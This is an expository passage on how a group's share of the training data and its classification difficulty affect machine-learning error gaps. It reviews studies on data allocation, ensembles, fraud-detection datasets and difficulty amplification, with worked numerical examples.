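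Rolf, Packer and colleagues address this weakness in the 2022 paper. They use the term "negative data externality" for cases where adding training data from some source increases a group's expected error, and note that scaling laws for several groups typically assume this doesn't happen. They give two simulated examples, each with groups A and B and a model that fits one straight line to both groups.

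In the first case, the true lines for the two groups have the same slope but different heights. The model can fit only one height, which causes model bias, as with the shared blood-marker cut-off. The harm to A keeps growing as B's numbers grow. Letting the model fit a separate height for each group fixes this.

In the second case, the same line is correct for both groups, but B's data are noisier and have a different spread. Adding a small or moderate number of examples from B makes the fitted line less accurate for A, while adding a very large number (about 100,000 or more in the simulation) makes it more accurate. Training two separate models would prevent the harm but lose this benefit, so the researchers suggest weighting the groups differently in training.

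They then looked for the same effect in real data from Goodreads. They trained a linear model to tell five-star reviews from the rest, held the number of reviews in one genre fixed, and added reviews from another. The added reviews tended to help when the first genre had few reviews, but made the model slightly worse at ranking that genre's reviews once it had plenty. Their explanation is that, for a small group, the reduction in variance outweighs the harm from pulling the model towards the other group's best model, while a large group has little variance left to reduce.

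The harm on Goodreads was small, as the researchers acknowledge, and fell mainly on genres that already had plenty of reviews. This suggests that the formula's assumption is safer for a rare group than for a common one. In a second test, they trained small language models of various sizes to recognise toxic comments, starting with all the comments that mentioned one group, such as women or Muslims, and then adding the rest of the data. The added data again lowered performance in some cases. Models with more layers tended to do better overall, but for these two groups the added data lowered the performance of some deeper models more, so simply using a bigger model may not prevent the harm.

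Larger losses can occur when the extra data come from a different source. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found that when health data are pooled from dissimilar sources, adding a source can lower accuracy for the worst-served subgroup. They attribute this to a trade-off between the benefit of more data and the harm of making the training data less like the cases the model will face. In *When More is Less* (2023), adding an external dataset lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 43% of the tasks tested, and in 51% when the combined set was cut to the size of the original one. So part of the benefit of the external data came from quantity alone, which the τ term describes. The rest depended on what the data contained, which the formula does not include.

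When the training data include more than two groups, the formula also adds all their examples into a single n, so 1,000 examples from a very similar group count the same as 1,000 from a very different one. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) criticises a law for language-model training on similar grounds, because it predicts the loss on one kind of text from that kind's share of the data and treats all the other kinds as interchangeable. A law with a separate term for each kind predicted the losses more accurately, both on the mixtures used to fit it and on new ones. However, such a law needs more parameters, and the existing ones are already hard to estimate.

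### An attempt to repeat the fits

Alloula and colleagues tried to fit the formula to their own experiments and gave up on it. They were training models to detect fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, and varied both the allocation and the number of examples. Following the original procedure, they obtained these values for two attributes, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

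| Group | σ | p | τ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.30 ± 0.00 | 3,137 ± 13,746 | 0.302 ± 0.020 |
| Men | 278 ± 647 | 2.00 ± 0.65 | 3,002 ± 13,853 | 0.348 ± 0.019 |
| Side-view X-rays | 4.8 ± 6.5 | 0.85 ± 0.39 | 1.5 ± 4.7 | 0.0 ± 1.4 |
| Front-view X-rays | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 0.26 ± 0.34 | 2.2 ± 8.9 | 0.0 ± 1.6 |

In the first two rows, σ is zero for women and 278 for men, but both fits describe a loss that hardly changes with the number of images from the group itself. With p = 2, σ = 278 adds less than 0.001 to the loss once there are 10,000 images of men (278²/10,000² ≈ 0.0008). The difference in σ is therefore not evidence that men's own images matter far more than women's. The estimates also changed a great deal when the researchers made small changes to the fitting method or to which data points they included.

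Their explanation is that some groups don't benefit from a higher allocation. If a curve is flat, many combinations of σ and p fit it equally well. The groups in *Representation Matters* all had curves that sloped downwards, which helped the fitting procedure narrow down σ and p.

For men and women, the fit locates the floors in the table fairly precisely, because the loss is already close to them. For the two X-ray views, the loss does respond to allocation, but the fit barely constrains the floor. These fits therefore cannot show whether scarcity and difficulty would add or multiply for either view.

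This is a somewhat harsh test of the formula. Alloula and colleagues start with a model already trained on a random sample of the dataset, including both groups, and then vary the allocation in a second round of training. Even when a group's second-round allocation is 0%, the model has already trained on examples from that group. The power-law term counts only the second-round examples, so it may be a poor measure of how much the model has learned about the group. Even so, many developers now adapt models that someone else has trained, and a formula that needs an accurate count of each group's examples is of limited use to them.

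Instead of the power law, Alloula and colleagues fit a straight line to each group's performance as its allocation rises from 0% to 100%. The slope is much more stable. When they retrained the whole network, the average slope of the loss was −0.027 for X-ray view and −0.003 for sex, so allocation mattered about nine times as much for X-ray view. They attribute such differences to latent separation, the distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups when the label is held fixed.

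The straight line leaves out the bend in the true curves. Alloula and colleagues found that the loss changed about twice as fast, on average, in the outermost tenths of the allocation range as over the whole range. A line also never levels off, so it can show that a group would benefit from a larger share of a fixed training set, but not how much of the group's error would remain with unlimited data.

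## What happens when group size and difficulty are varied independently?

In a real dataset, a developer can change a group's share by adding or removing examples, but usually can't make one group's chest X-rays easier or harder to read. With artificial data, an experimenter can set both size and difficulty. Claucich and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that a balanced training set works best when two groups are equally hard to classify. As one group gets harder, the best training set includes more of that group. How well this applies to real groups depends on what makes them hard.

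### Artificial patients

Each artificial patient is a point on a plane. Patients are male or female and healthy or diseased, and each of the four combinations is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points with a standard deviation of 0.2. The centres of the clouds lie symmetrically around the origin, so the training method has no built-in bias towards either group. A small neural network learns to separate diseased from healthy patients, and every training set contains equal numbers of both.

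Claucich and colleagues varied the men's allocation from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with women making up the rest. They raised the difficulty only for women, an arbitrary choice. In one experiment, they flipped the labels of a random 0% to 50% of the women in steps of five points, which gave 121 combinations of allocation and difficulty. In the other, they rotated the ideal boundary between healthy and diseased women by 0 to 45 degrees in steps of five. For each combination in either experiment, they trained 20 networks on the same examples, each with a different random starting point, and they repeated the procedure on five splits of the data.

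### Why flipped labels make a group harder

A flipped label records a diseased woman as healthy, or a healthy woman as diseased. Suppose a fraction η of the women with certain measurements have the disease, and an experimenter flips a random share ρ of their labels. The fraction with a "diseased" label is then

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η

With η = 0.9 and ρ = 0.4, this comes to 0.58. The labels are much less informative than before, but most of them are still "diseased". The same holds for any ρ below 0.5, so flipping labels only makes the ideal boundary harder to find, without moving it.

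More examples can make up for this. Suppose all the women with certain measurements are diseased, and a model predicts whichever label is most common among them in the training set. It will be wrong this often:

| Similar women in the training set | 25% of labels flipped | 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 11 | 3% | 25% |
| 101 | almost never | 2% |

With half of the labels flipped, they would contain no information, and extra examples would not help.

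This recovery is only possible if the test labels are correct, and the accuracy figures imply that they were. When women made up 80% of the training set and 40% of their training labels were flipped, pooling 20 networks gave an accuracy of 78.3%. There was almost no gap between the sexes, so accuracy for women was also about 78%. If 40% of the women's test labels had been wrong too, even perfect diagnoses would have matched only 60% of them.

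So in this experiment the classifier needs more examples to learn the women's group, but its error floor for them is not high. In the formula from *Representation Matters*, flipping the labels raises σ² and does not change δ. Many real groups are hard because of noise, which more examples cannot reduce. Unlike this noise, wrong training labels can also be corrected.

### Why a tilted boundary makes a group harder

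The rotation experiment relies on the penalty mentioned earlier, L1 regularization, which grows with the sum of the absolute values of the model's weights. This penalty favours rules that use few inputs, so it works against the women's tilted boundary.

Suppose a model separates the classes with a single straight line tilted by an angle θ, and its confidence at a given distance from the line doesn't depend on the tilt. The penalty is then proportional to cos θ + sin θ, which is 1 for a horizontal line, 1.37 at 30 degrees and at most 1.41, at 45 degrees. The model can reduce the penalty by tilting the line less than the women's data require, but it then misclassifies some women. A neural network can draw more complicated boundaries, so this calculation is only a rough guide to what happened in the experiment.

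This kind of difficulty differs from label flipping, which mainly adds variance. If the penalty keeps the same weight relative to the average training error, it shifts the boundary away from the best one for women no matter how many examples there are, so the resulting error is model bias. Claucich and colleagues class both as difficulty because both lower women's accuracy under balanced training.

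### The best mix shifts towards the harder group

With no flipped labels, the gap was smallest at a 50-50 split. As the share of flipped labels rose, the best allocation for women rose too, to as much as 80%.

Claucich and colleagues trained ensembles (sets of networks whose outputs they pooled) on either a balanced dataset or one that was 20% male and 80% female. When they flipped 25% of the women's labels, the error gap between men and women was 1.3 percentage points smaller with the balanced set. When they flipped 40%, the gap was 10.6 points smaller with the 20-80 set, a difference that made up most of the balanced set's gap.

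These comparisons use the absolute gap, which doesn't show which group has the lower accuracy. In the balanced set, it was women. In the 20-80 set, single networks were 1.9 points less accurate for men, even with 40% of the women's labels flipped, and pooling 20 networks almost eliminated this difference. So the 1.3-point advantage of balance at 25% comes from comparing a gap where women had the lower accuracy with one where men did. Past the best mix, adding more examples of women would widen the gap again, with lower accuracy for men.

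The tilted boundary gave a similar but milder result. A 40-60 mix of men and women produced a smaller gap and higher accuracy for women than a 50-50 mix.

In the flipping experiment, the mix with the smallest gap also had the highest overall accuracy. The formula from *Representation Matters* does not generally predict that the two will coincide. In the earlier worked example, the invented slow-to-learn group had twice the σ² of the other group. If both groups count equally in the test data, overall error is lowest when the slow group supplies about 61% of the training set, but the gap only closes at 80%. Claucich and colleagues tried allocations ten points apart, so they might have missed a small difference between the two best mixes, but not one this large. Perhaps their learning curves have a different shape, or sharing a network affects the errors more than the formula allows.

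### Photographs and X-rays

Claucich and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real images. They took ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on a large photo collection, and trained it further on CelebA or CheXpert. For CheXpert, they kept one X-ray per patient and merged six findings, including pneumonia and edema, into a "lung opacity" label.

| Dataset | Harder group under balanced training | Best mix (men-women) |
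|---|---|---|
| CelebA (blond or not) | Men | 80-20 |
| CheXpert (lung opacity) | Women, slightly | 40-60 |

In CelebA, moving from the commonly recommended 50-50 split to 80-20 reduced the gap by 3.4 points, improved results for the men, and raised overall accuracy by 0.45%.

But these tests vary only the allocation. The difficulty comes with the images, and the researchers inferred it from the gap under balanced training. Defining difficulty this way almost guarantees the direction of the shift. If men have more errors at 50-50, and each group's error falls as its share rises, the gap can only close where men make up more than half. The definition doesn't guarantee the size of the shift or the small gain in overall accuracy, so the tests do add those two findings. Bell and Sagun's CIFAR-100 experiments instead vary difficulty while keeping the groups equal in size.

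These results also don't show why men in CelebA are harder to classify. Their photographs might be more varied, so that the network needs more of them to learn equally well, or their hair colour might be more ambiguous. More photographs would help a lot in the first case but much less in the second. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by enlarging the training set at a fixed 80-20 mix and checking whether the network's error on men levels off.

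The CheXpert result is weaker evidence because the gap under balanced training was already small, and a search over several mixes can easily find a slightly better one by chance. The best mix also depends on the size of the ensemble. At the 40-60 mix, accuracy for women overtook accuracy for men in larger ensembles; pooling 20 networks improved women's accuracy by 4.4%. A developer planning to use a large ensemble might therefore want a different mix from one planning to use a single network.

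### When pooling networks narrows the gap

In the artificial data, pooling several networks raised accuracy for both groups and narrowed the gap at every noise level and allocation Claucich and colleagues tried. The group with lower accuracy also improved more as the task got harder. In CelebA, at the 80-20 mix, pooling raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 points for women.

An earlier paper, *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023), reported that ensembles of identical networks reduce error most for the worst-performing groups, and that this effect grows with the severity of image corruption. In most of its experiments, however, the "groups" were the categories the model predicts.

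Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*. They trained 1,000 networks on photographs of faces and chest X-rays and compared single networks with ensembles of ten on 15 combinations of task and group. Ensembles improved performance in all 15, but often favoured the group that was already better off. When the task was to predict from a photograph whether a person was under 40, ensembles raised accuracy by 2.2 points but widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates by 1.7 points. The largest changes tended to widen gaps, though some gaps narrowed. For gender prediction, for instance, the gap in true positive rates between younger and older people shrank by 0.7 points.

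The two studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Claucich and colleagues compared overall accuracy, while Schweighofer and colleagues compared true positive rates, false positive rates and the share of positive predictions. In the age task, pooling raised the true positive rate only for men, but it lowered the false positive rate for both groups, and more for women. Women therefore also benefited from the ensemble, but comparing only true positive rates would miss this.

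The main reason for the different results is probably variance. Pooling only helps where networks make different predictions, and Schweighofer and colleagues measured this "predictive diversity" for each group. For a single case, it is the logarithm of the probability that the ensemble assigns to the true label, minus the average of the same logarithm over its members. If two networks assign the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the ensemble assigns 0.7, and the diversity is

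ln 0.7 − (ln 0.9 + ln 0.5)/2 ≈ 0.04

If both assign 0.7, diversity is zero and pooling changes nothing. Diversity differed between groups in the tasks where ensembles affected the groups differently, and was similar in the other tasks.

They tested this explanation by training networks to tell T-shirts from shirts in FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Each input for one group was the same picture twice, while each input for the other was two different pictures of the same type of garment. Networks can use either picture or a combination of the two, so their predictions differ more on the group with two different pictures. Pooling the networks' predictions improved accuracy for that group and made no significant difference for the other, which widened the gap. In a second version, they mixed the extra picture with random noise. The less noise they used, the more diverse the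 predictions became and the more the ensemble changed the gap.

The group that gained here was the easier one, because two different pictures contain more information than one. In the experiment with flipped labels, the harder group was hard because its training data was noisy, which makes networks disagree. Both results make sense if ensembles help the group on which networks disagree most, whether that group is hard or easy. A group that is hard because its inputs lack information may gain little from ensembling.

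This could also explain why the two teams got different results on CheXpert. Claucich and colleagues used a reduced dataset and saw a large improvement for women. Schweighofer and colleagues trained each network on far more images, used a different label ("no finding"), and saw only a small overall improvement and no measurable change in the true positive rate gap between the sexes. With more training data, the networks in an ensemble usually disagree less, so there is less disagreement to average out.

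The networks in Claucich and colleagues' ensembles were all trained on the same examples. Combining the networks' predictions averages out the randomness of training. It can't correct an error that comes from an unrepresentative sample of a small group, because all the networks share that sample, so it doesn't replace collecting more examples.

Pooling the networks' votes can even make a group worse off. Suppose three networks each detect 60% of a group's diseased patients, and their errors are independent. A majority vote detects 64.8%. If each detects only 40%, the vote detects 35.2%. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) gives a condition under which voting cannot reduce the share of a group's diseased patients detected. Roughly, among those patients, the networks must be confidently right at least as often as they are confidently wrong. In tests on two medical datasets, no group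 met the condition when the detection rate required for it was below 50%. Even when every group meets the condition, the gap between groups can widen, because one may gain more than another.

Schweighofer and colleagues undid the extra unfairness by setting a separate decision threshold for each group after training. In the age task, this brought the gap back to the level of a single network while keeping the ensemble's higher accuracy. Rystrøm and colleagues object that the method requires knowing each person's group, which an image doesn't record, and that setting the thresholds reliably takes a lot of held-out data, which small groups are the least likely to have.

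### Class size and complexity

Researchers varied size and difficulty independently long before this, but for classes instead of subgroups. A class is a label that a model predicts, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", and class imbalance means that one label is much rarer than another.

In *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets* (2000), Japkowicz used 125 artificial tasks that combined five levels each of complexity, training set size and imbalance. Each input was a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest task, numbers below 0.5 belonged to one class and numbers above it to the other. Each further level of complexity doubled the number of intervals, which alternated between the two classes, up to 32. Training sets started with about 300 to 5,000 examples, and she then kept between a sixteenth and all of the examples in one class. The test data always had 50 points per interval, so the two classes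 were equally common in testing.

On the simplest task, a neural network did equally well at every level of imbalance. Imbalance did more harm as the task became more complex, up to the fourth level of complexity. This looks like the multiplicative pattern in the scaling law, where a rare group loses more from each missing example if the classifier learns that group slowly.

The size of the training set didn't seem to affect the harm. This fits the scaling law less well, because under that law a group with a fixed small share has less excess error as the training set grows. But Japkowicz warns that the results varied a great deal even after averaging five runs, so they may be too noisy to show such a trend. She also reported only the best of four network sizes for each task, which could hide some of the harm.

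Japkowicz and Stephen (2002) extended the study to decision trees and support vector machines, which separate classes with the widest possible margin. They found decision trees the most sensitive to imbalance, while support vector machines seemed insensitive to it. So how much rarity hurts accuracy depends on the learning method as well as the task.

Both studies raised complexity for both classes at once, rather than making one class harder than the other. The experiments can therefore show rarity and difficulty compounding, but not cancelling, which happens when the common group is the harder one.

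### Bank fraud

For subgroups, the closest parallel is a set of six artificial datasets about bank-account fraud. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, generated them with a neural network trained on real applications to open an account. Each has a million applications, which the researchers divide into applicants over 50 and everyone else. Three of the datasets differ from the original mix in ways that matter here:

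| Dataset | Group sizes | Fraud rates | Ease of detecting fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% and 23% | 0.9% and 1.8% | As generated |
| Variant I | 90% and 10% | Equal | As generated |
| Variant II | 50% and 50% | 0.4% and 1.9% | As generated |
| Variant III | 50% and 50% | Equal | Easier for one group |

The researchers created the difference in Variant III by adding two columns that help separate fraud from legitimate applications in only one group. In the other two variants, a difference between the groups disappears after six months. One variant mimics biased collection of training data, and the other mimics fraudsters who adapt.

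Jesus and colleagues trained 100 models on each dataset and compared the groups' false positive rates, the share of legitimate applicants flagged as fraudsters. On the base data, the most accurate models flagged legitimate older applicants more than three times as often as younger ones. Many models were fairer on Variant I, although its minority group was less than half as large. But Variant I also equalised the groups' fraud rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. No dataset in the suite has a group that is both small and hard to classify, so the results cannot show how the two factors combine.

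A companion paper, *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), isolates group size more cleanly by randomly assigning each of more than 500,000 real applications to group A or B, with A making up 50%, 90% or 99% of the total. Over ten random assignments, neither group had consistently higher error, even at 99 to 1. But individual assignments could produce large gaps in either direction, and these became more common as the groups became more unequal in size.

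The average result is expected, because when membership is random the two groups are statistically identical, and an example from A is as informative about B as one of B's own. In the scaling law, this corresponds to σ = 0, where only the total number of examples matters. Under-representation raises a group's error only if its examples differ from the other group's.

The large gaps in individual assignments are harder to interpret. About 1% of applications are fraudulent and two of the eight months are set aside for testing, so a group with 1% of the applications has only around a dozen fraud cases in the test data. Missing two more would raise its false negative rate by about 17 points. Some of the spread therefore comes from measuring error on so few fraud cases, and may be unrelated to how well the model learned.

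Pombal and colleagues also varied difficulty while keeping the groups equal in size and fraud rate. They added columns that made fraud easier to detect in group B than in group A. Group A then had more false positives and more missed fraud. Removing the group label from the inputs widened the gap in false positives. Random forests, which had been the fairest models in the other experiments, became the least fair.

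They also ran two experiments in which they flipped training labels in one direction only. In the first, they relabelled some of A's legitimate applications as fraud, which doubled its apparent fraud rate, and left the test labels unchanged. The models then wrongly flagged more of A's legitimate applicants. In the second, A actually had twice B's fraud rate, and they relabelled some of A's fraud as legitimate until the two rates looked equal. The groups' error rates then tended to even out. Claucich and colleagues flipped labels in both directions at random, which left the ideal boundary in place. One-sided flips instead shift the whole group's apparent risk up or down, and more data with the same errors would only make the models fit that shifted risk more closely.

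### Measuring difficulty before training

All these experiments either build the difficulty in or infer it from a trained model. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *Uncovering Fairness through Data Complexity as an Early Indicator*, tried to measure it from the data in advance. They calculated 14 complexity measures separately for a privileged and an unprivileged group, including the fraction of cases close to the boundary between classes and how unequal the class sizes are. They then searched 73 artificial datasets for rules of the form "if the groups differ by more than 0.1 on this measure, the model will be unfair", and checked the rules on 30 real datasets.

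A nearest-neighbour classifier had unequal true positive rates in 91% of the artificial datasets whose groups differed in their share of borderline cases, about 3.5 times the proportion across all artificial datasets. For the real datasets, the figure was 56%, or 1.4 times the overall proportion. A difference in the share of borderline cases therefore had some predictive value on real data, but far less than on artificial data.

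The most common rules involved class imbalance. If one group had a more unequal split between positive and negative labels, models usually gave the two groups different shares of positive predictions. This difference isn't evidence about error gaps, because a model with no errors can produce it too. If 30% of men and 10% of women in a dataset earn high incomes, such a model would predict high incomes for those same percentages.

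The researchers also tested rarity by randomly removing members of one group from seven of the artificial datasets, keeping about 0.3% of them in the most extreme case. Nearly all the resulting models stayed within the study's fairness limits, which allow differences of up to 0.1. Yet several complexity measures differed sharply between the groups, including one based on the number of spheres needed to cover the data. Random removal doesn't make the underlying task harder, so these differences must come from sample size. A developer who found such a difference in real data could not tell whether the smaller group was harder to classify or just smaller. Computing the measures on equally large samples from both groups would remove most of this ambiguity.

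## Does training groups together make the harder group worse off?

Joint training sometimes makes the harder group worse off, but a wider gap doesn't by itself show that it has. The experiments with artificial patients used one model trained on both groups, so they can't show how each group would have fared with its own model. Bell and Sagun trained models on the groups both jointly and separately, with equal numbers of examples from each group. Joint training widened the gap between easy and hard groups by about a fifth in a widely used image network, but narrowed it by about a sixth in an older, simpler one.

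### Measuring the effect of a shared model

The estimated disparity, one of the definitions of difficulty given earlier, is the gap in accuracy between models trained separately on equal numbers of examples from two groups, α and β. The observed disparity is the gap in accuracy when a single model trains on both groups. The amplification factor is the ratio of the two:

k = |A_α(joint) − A_β(joint)| / |A_α(α alone) − A_β(β alone)|

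Here A is accuracy on the group in the subscript, and the brackets show the training data. Joint training has widened the gap if k is above 1, which is called difficulty amplification, and narrowed it if k is below 1.

Because k compares gaps, it doesn't show whether either group is better or worse off. These invented accuracies illustrate the problem:

| Training | Easy group | Hard group | Gap | k |
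|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 95% | 85% | 10 points | – |
| Joint, outcome 1 | 94% | 82% | 12 points | 1.2 |
| Joint, outcome 2 | 98% | 86% | 12 points | 1.2 |
| Joint, outcome 3 | 88% | 80% | 8 points | 0.8 |

In outcome 1, joint training harms the hard group. In outcome 2, the hard group gains one point, and the gap widens only because the easy group gains three. Outcome 3 has the smallest gap but is the worst for both groups. Anyone using k to decide whether the groups should share a model therefore also needs the four accuracies.

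The ratio also becomes unstable when the estimated disparity is small. If the gap between groups is 0.5 points with separate models and 1.5 points with a joint model, k is 3, even though the gap grew by only one point, which could easily be chance. In an appendix, Bell and Sagun estimate k as the slope of a line fitted to 30 tasks, which keeps a single task with a very small denominator from dominating the result.

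### Simplicity bias

Bell and Sagun attribute amplification to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average loss on one small batch of examples after another. A simple pattern lowers the loss quickly because many examples change the weights in the same direction. A complicated pattern may require combinations of features that the network hasn't yet learned.

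Earlier research used this tendency to explain why networks learn the most common class first and why they rely on spurious correlations. Bell and Sagun argue that it may also lead a network to fit any class or group that is simple for it at the expense of more complex ones, even when all are equally common.

The easy group's early lead may not last. With cross-entropy loss, each example pushes up the score for its correct label with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. An easy example with p = 0.99 exerts a push of 0.01, and a hard one with p = 0.6 exerts a push of 0.4, forty times as much. Once the network fits the easy group, most of the push therefore comes from the hard group. The early lead affects the final model only if it changes the network in a way that later training doesn't undo. For example, the network might build its internal features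 around the easy group and then memorise the hard group's training examples, which would not help with new cases. Exact theories of training dynamics can predict when such a lead persists.

A value of k above 1 can have causes other than simplicity bias. In the earlier blood-marker example, separate models were perfect for both sexes, while the best shared cut-off misclassified 10% of women. The gap rose from zero to ten points, so k would be infinite. This happened because the shared model was too limited to represent both rules, not because of the order in which it learned them.

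### Pairs of categories from CIFAR-100

The main experiment uses CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. Bell and Sagun had already measured how hard it was to tell various pairs of categories apart. They then combined an easy pair and a hard pair into one task and treated each pair as a subgroup. The subgroups had equal numbers of images, and neither was associated with a particular label, so group size and spurious correlation could not explain any gap between them.

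The factor k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller network design from the 1990s. If separate training produced a gap of 10 points, joint training would widen it to 11.9 points in ResNet-18 and narrow it to 8.4 in LeNet. In ResNet-18, 10 of the 11.9 points (84%) would reflect the difference in difficulty, and joint training would add the rest.

If the margin on the ResNet-18 figure is a standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 0.95 to 1.43, which includes 1, the value for no amplification. If the margin already represents a 95% interval, the range excludes 1. LeNet's figure is below 1 on either reading, so the evidence that joint training can narrow a gap is firmer than the evidence that it can widen one.

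Bell and Sagun also varied four settings that affect how complicated a rule a network ends up with:

- width, the number of units in each layer;
- training time, which they shortened by stopping early;
- weight decay, a penalty on large weights;
- a gradient penalty, which discourages steep changes.

They found that amplification depends on the model and affects commonly used models of the kind developers select for their average score. A developer who picks the model with the highest overall accuracy may therefore pick one that widens the gap.

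A simple model may have a small gap because it does badly on everyone, a problem Bell and Sagun acknowledge. A small gap is therefore not enough reason for developers to use simpler models. Dividing by the estimated disparity corrects for some of this, because the separate models are equally simple. But the joint model has to handle two tasks with the same limited capacity, so it may lose accuracy on the easy group that a separate model would have kept. Outcome 3 in the table is an example.

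The two measurements also use different amounts of data. Each separate model trains on one group's images, while the joint model trains on both groups' images, twice as many in total. In the scaling law from *Representation Matters*, doubling the total lowers the part of the error that examples from any group can reduce. If that part is larger for the hard group, the extra data alone would narrow the gap. LeNet's k of 0.84 might partly reflect this, and ResNet-18's 1.19 might then understate the harm from sharing a model. If the easy group benefits more, the extra data would widen the gap, and 1.19 might overstate the harm. Training another joint model on half of each group's images would help separate the effect of the total from the effect of sharing, although it would also halve the number of examples from each group.

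### Theory and a test on coloured digits

The closest follow-up, which shares both original authors, is *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024). It analyses the same ratio in ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, and in a version that serves as a simplified model of a neural network. Amplification appears in the theory with balanced groups, so it isn't peculiar to photographs or to ResNet-18.

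The theory also suggests that there may be an optimal amount of regularisation or training time for avoiding amplification, so a developer who finds that some weight decay helps cannot assume that more would help further. Some differences in error between groups remain no matter how many parameters the model has.

The direction of the effect varies. When Subramonian and colleagues trained a convolutional network on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, joint training shrank the gap. This and the LeNet result make it hard to treat amplification as the normal outcome of sharing a model.

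### Faces and household objects

Bell and Sagun looked for amplification in two collections of real photographs, FairFace and Dollar Street. In both, the gaps were larger than separate training would predict, even though the groups were balanced. FairFace contains faces chosen to represent seven racial groups more evenly than earlier collections did. Dollar Street shows everyday objects in homes around the world, across a wide range of incomes. For Dollar Street, they used features from a ResNet rather than the raw images.

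In other comparisons, the gap shrank under joint training. Several groups make many pairs, and some ratios will be above 1 and others below by chance alone. The photographs therefore show that amplification can affect real groups, but they are weak evidence about how often it does or how large it usually is.

They then gave the worst-served group about 1.6 times as many images, which narrowed the gap, roughly as expected if the group was slow to learn. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, 1.6 times as many examples cuts the reducible part of a group's error by 21%, because 1/√1.6 = 0.79. With an exponent of 1, the cut would be 37.5%.

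Oversampling the same group, by repeating images it already had, was less effective. Repetition gives a group more weight in the average loss but adds no information. If the hard group's only problem were that the easy group dominated training, extra weight should help nearly as much as extra images. The weaker result suggests that the group also lacked informative examples. However, a network that already fits every training image has little left to learn from a second copy, so repetition might fail even if the easy group had dominated earlier in training.

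A larger experiment on classes supports the same conclusion. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, gave harder classes more images and removed the easiest images from easier classes. They scored each image's difficulty by how far the network's score for the correct class exceeded its highest score for any other class, averaged over training. When they added real images they had set aside to the hard classes, the gap in recall (the share of a class's images the network identifies) between easy and hard classes fell by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. Duplicating existing images or blending pairs of them made little difference and occasionally widened the gap.

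Artificial images helped if they were hard enough. Adding the hardest images from an image generator cut the gap from 4.3 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 13.8 points on CIFAR-100, nearly twice the improvement from adding images chosen at random.

The networks raised recall on the hard classes by labelling more images as belonging to them, which also produced more false alarms. Gaps in precision, the share of a class's predicted members that really belong to it, therefore grew. Average recall and precision held steady or rose slightly, so the method didn't narrow the recall gap by making the networks worse overall.

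New data from the worst-served group does not always help either. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found that, in intensive-care records, the number of patients added from a subgroup did not predict how accuracy for that subgroup would change. Alloula and colleagues also found that some groups gained nothing from a larger share of the training data, but they warn that people could misuse such findings as an excuse not to invest in data about marginalised groups.

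### Other gaps in balanced data

Several later studies confirm that equal numbers of training examples don't produce equal accuracy. Most of them compare classes rather than groups of people, and they don't compare joint with separate training, so they are evidence about the effect of difficulty, but not about whether joint training amplifies it.

The differences can be enormous. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Classes Are Not Equal*, trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, a collection with nearly 1,000 training images for each class. It recognised every ostrich in the test set but only 16% of the images labelled "screen". Some of that difference may come from the labels, since ImageNet also has a class called "monitor". The pattern is much broader than one odd class, however. After sorting the classes into thirds by ResNet-50's accuracy, they obtained these averages:

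| Network on ImageNet | Easy third | Middle third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 81.1% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 94.1% | 82.6% | 61.5% |
| ViT-B | 95.4% | 86.6% | 68.9% |

ViT-B, the most accurate network here, has the smallest gap between easy and hard classes, at 26.5 points compared with 33.7 for ResNet-50. In the CIFAR-100 pairs, by contrast, the stronger network had the larger amplification factor. These findings are compatible because a better network can shrink both the estimated and observed disparities while their ratio rises. Some of ViT-B's advantage may also come from how the classes were divided. The thirds are based on ResNet-50's results, so its hard third includes classes on which it did badly by chance, and another network would probably do somewhat better on those classes.

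Cui and colleagues also found that hard classes and rare classes fail in different ways. A network tends to predict a class too seldom when it has few examples of it, but in balanced data it mistakes members of many other classes for the hard ones. Pukowski and Osmani found a matching pattern. On both datasets, a class's recall and precision had a correlation of at least 0.9, so the classes whose members the network often missed were also the ones it often predicted wrongly.

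Rare and hard classes may therefore need different remedies. When some classes are rare, the last layer of the network tends to have larger weights for the common ones, and rebalancing that layer improves accuracy on rare classes. On balanced ImageNet, these weights were already about equal in size. Cui and colleagues conclude that hard classes do worse because the network's internal representations of their images are more spread out and overlap more with those of other classes. Techniques that improve the representation, such as training on altered copies of images, helped the hard classes most. Giving hard classes more weight in training lowered accuracy on the easy ones.

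The size of the gap depends on the training method as well as the images. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gave 91.4% accuracy for automobiles and 62.5% for cats. A method that controls the margin by which the correct class must outscore the others raised these to 92.1% and 71.6%, and accuracy on the other eight classes improved too. Pukowski and Osmani's ResNet-18 networks identified 89% of the cats without any such method, so the images clearly weren't what limited accuracy to 62.5%.

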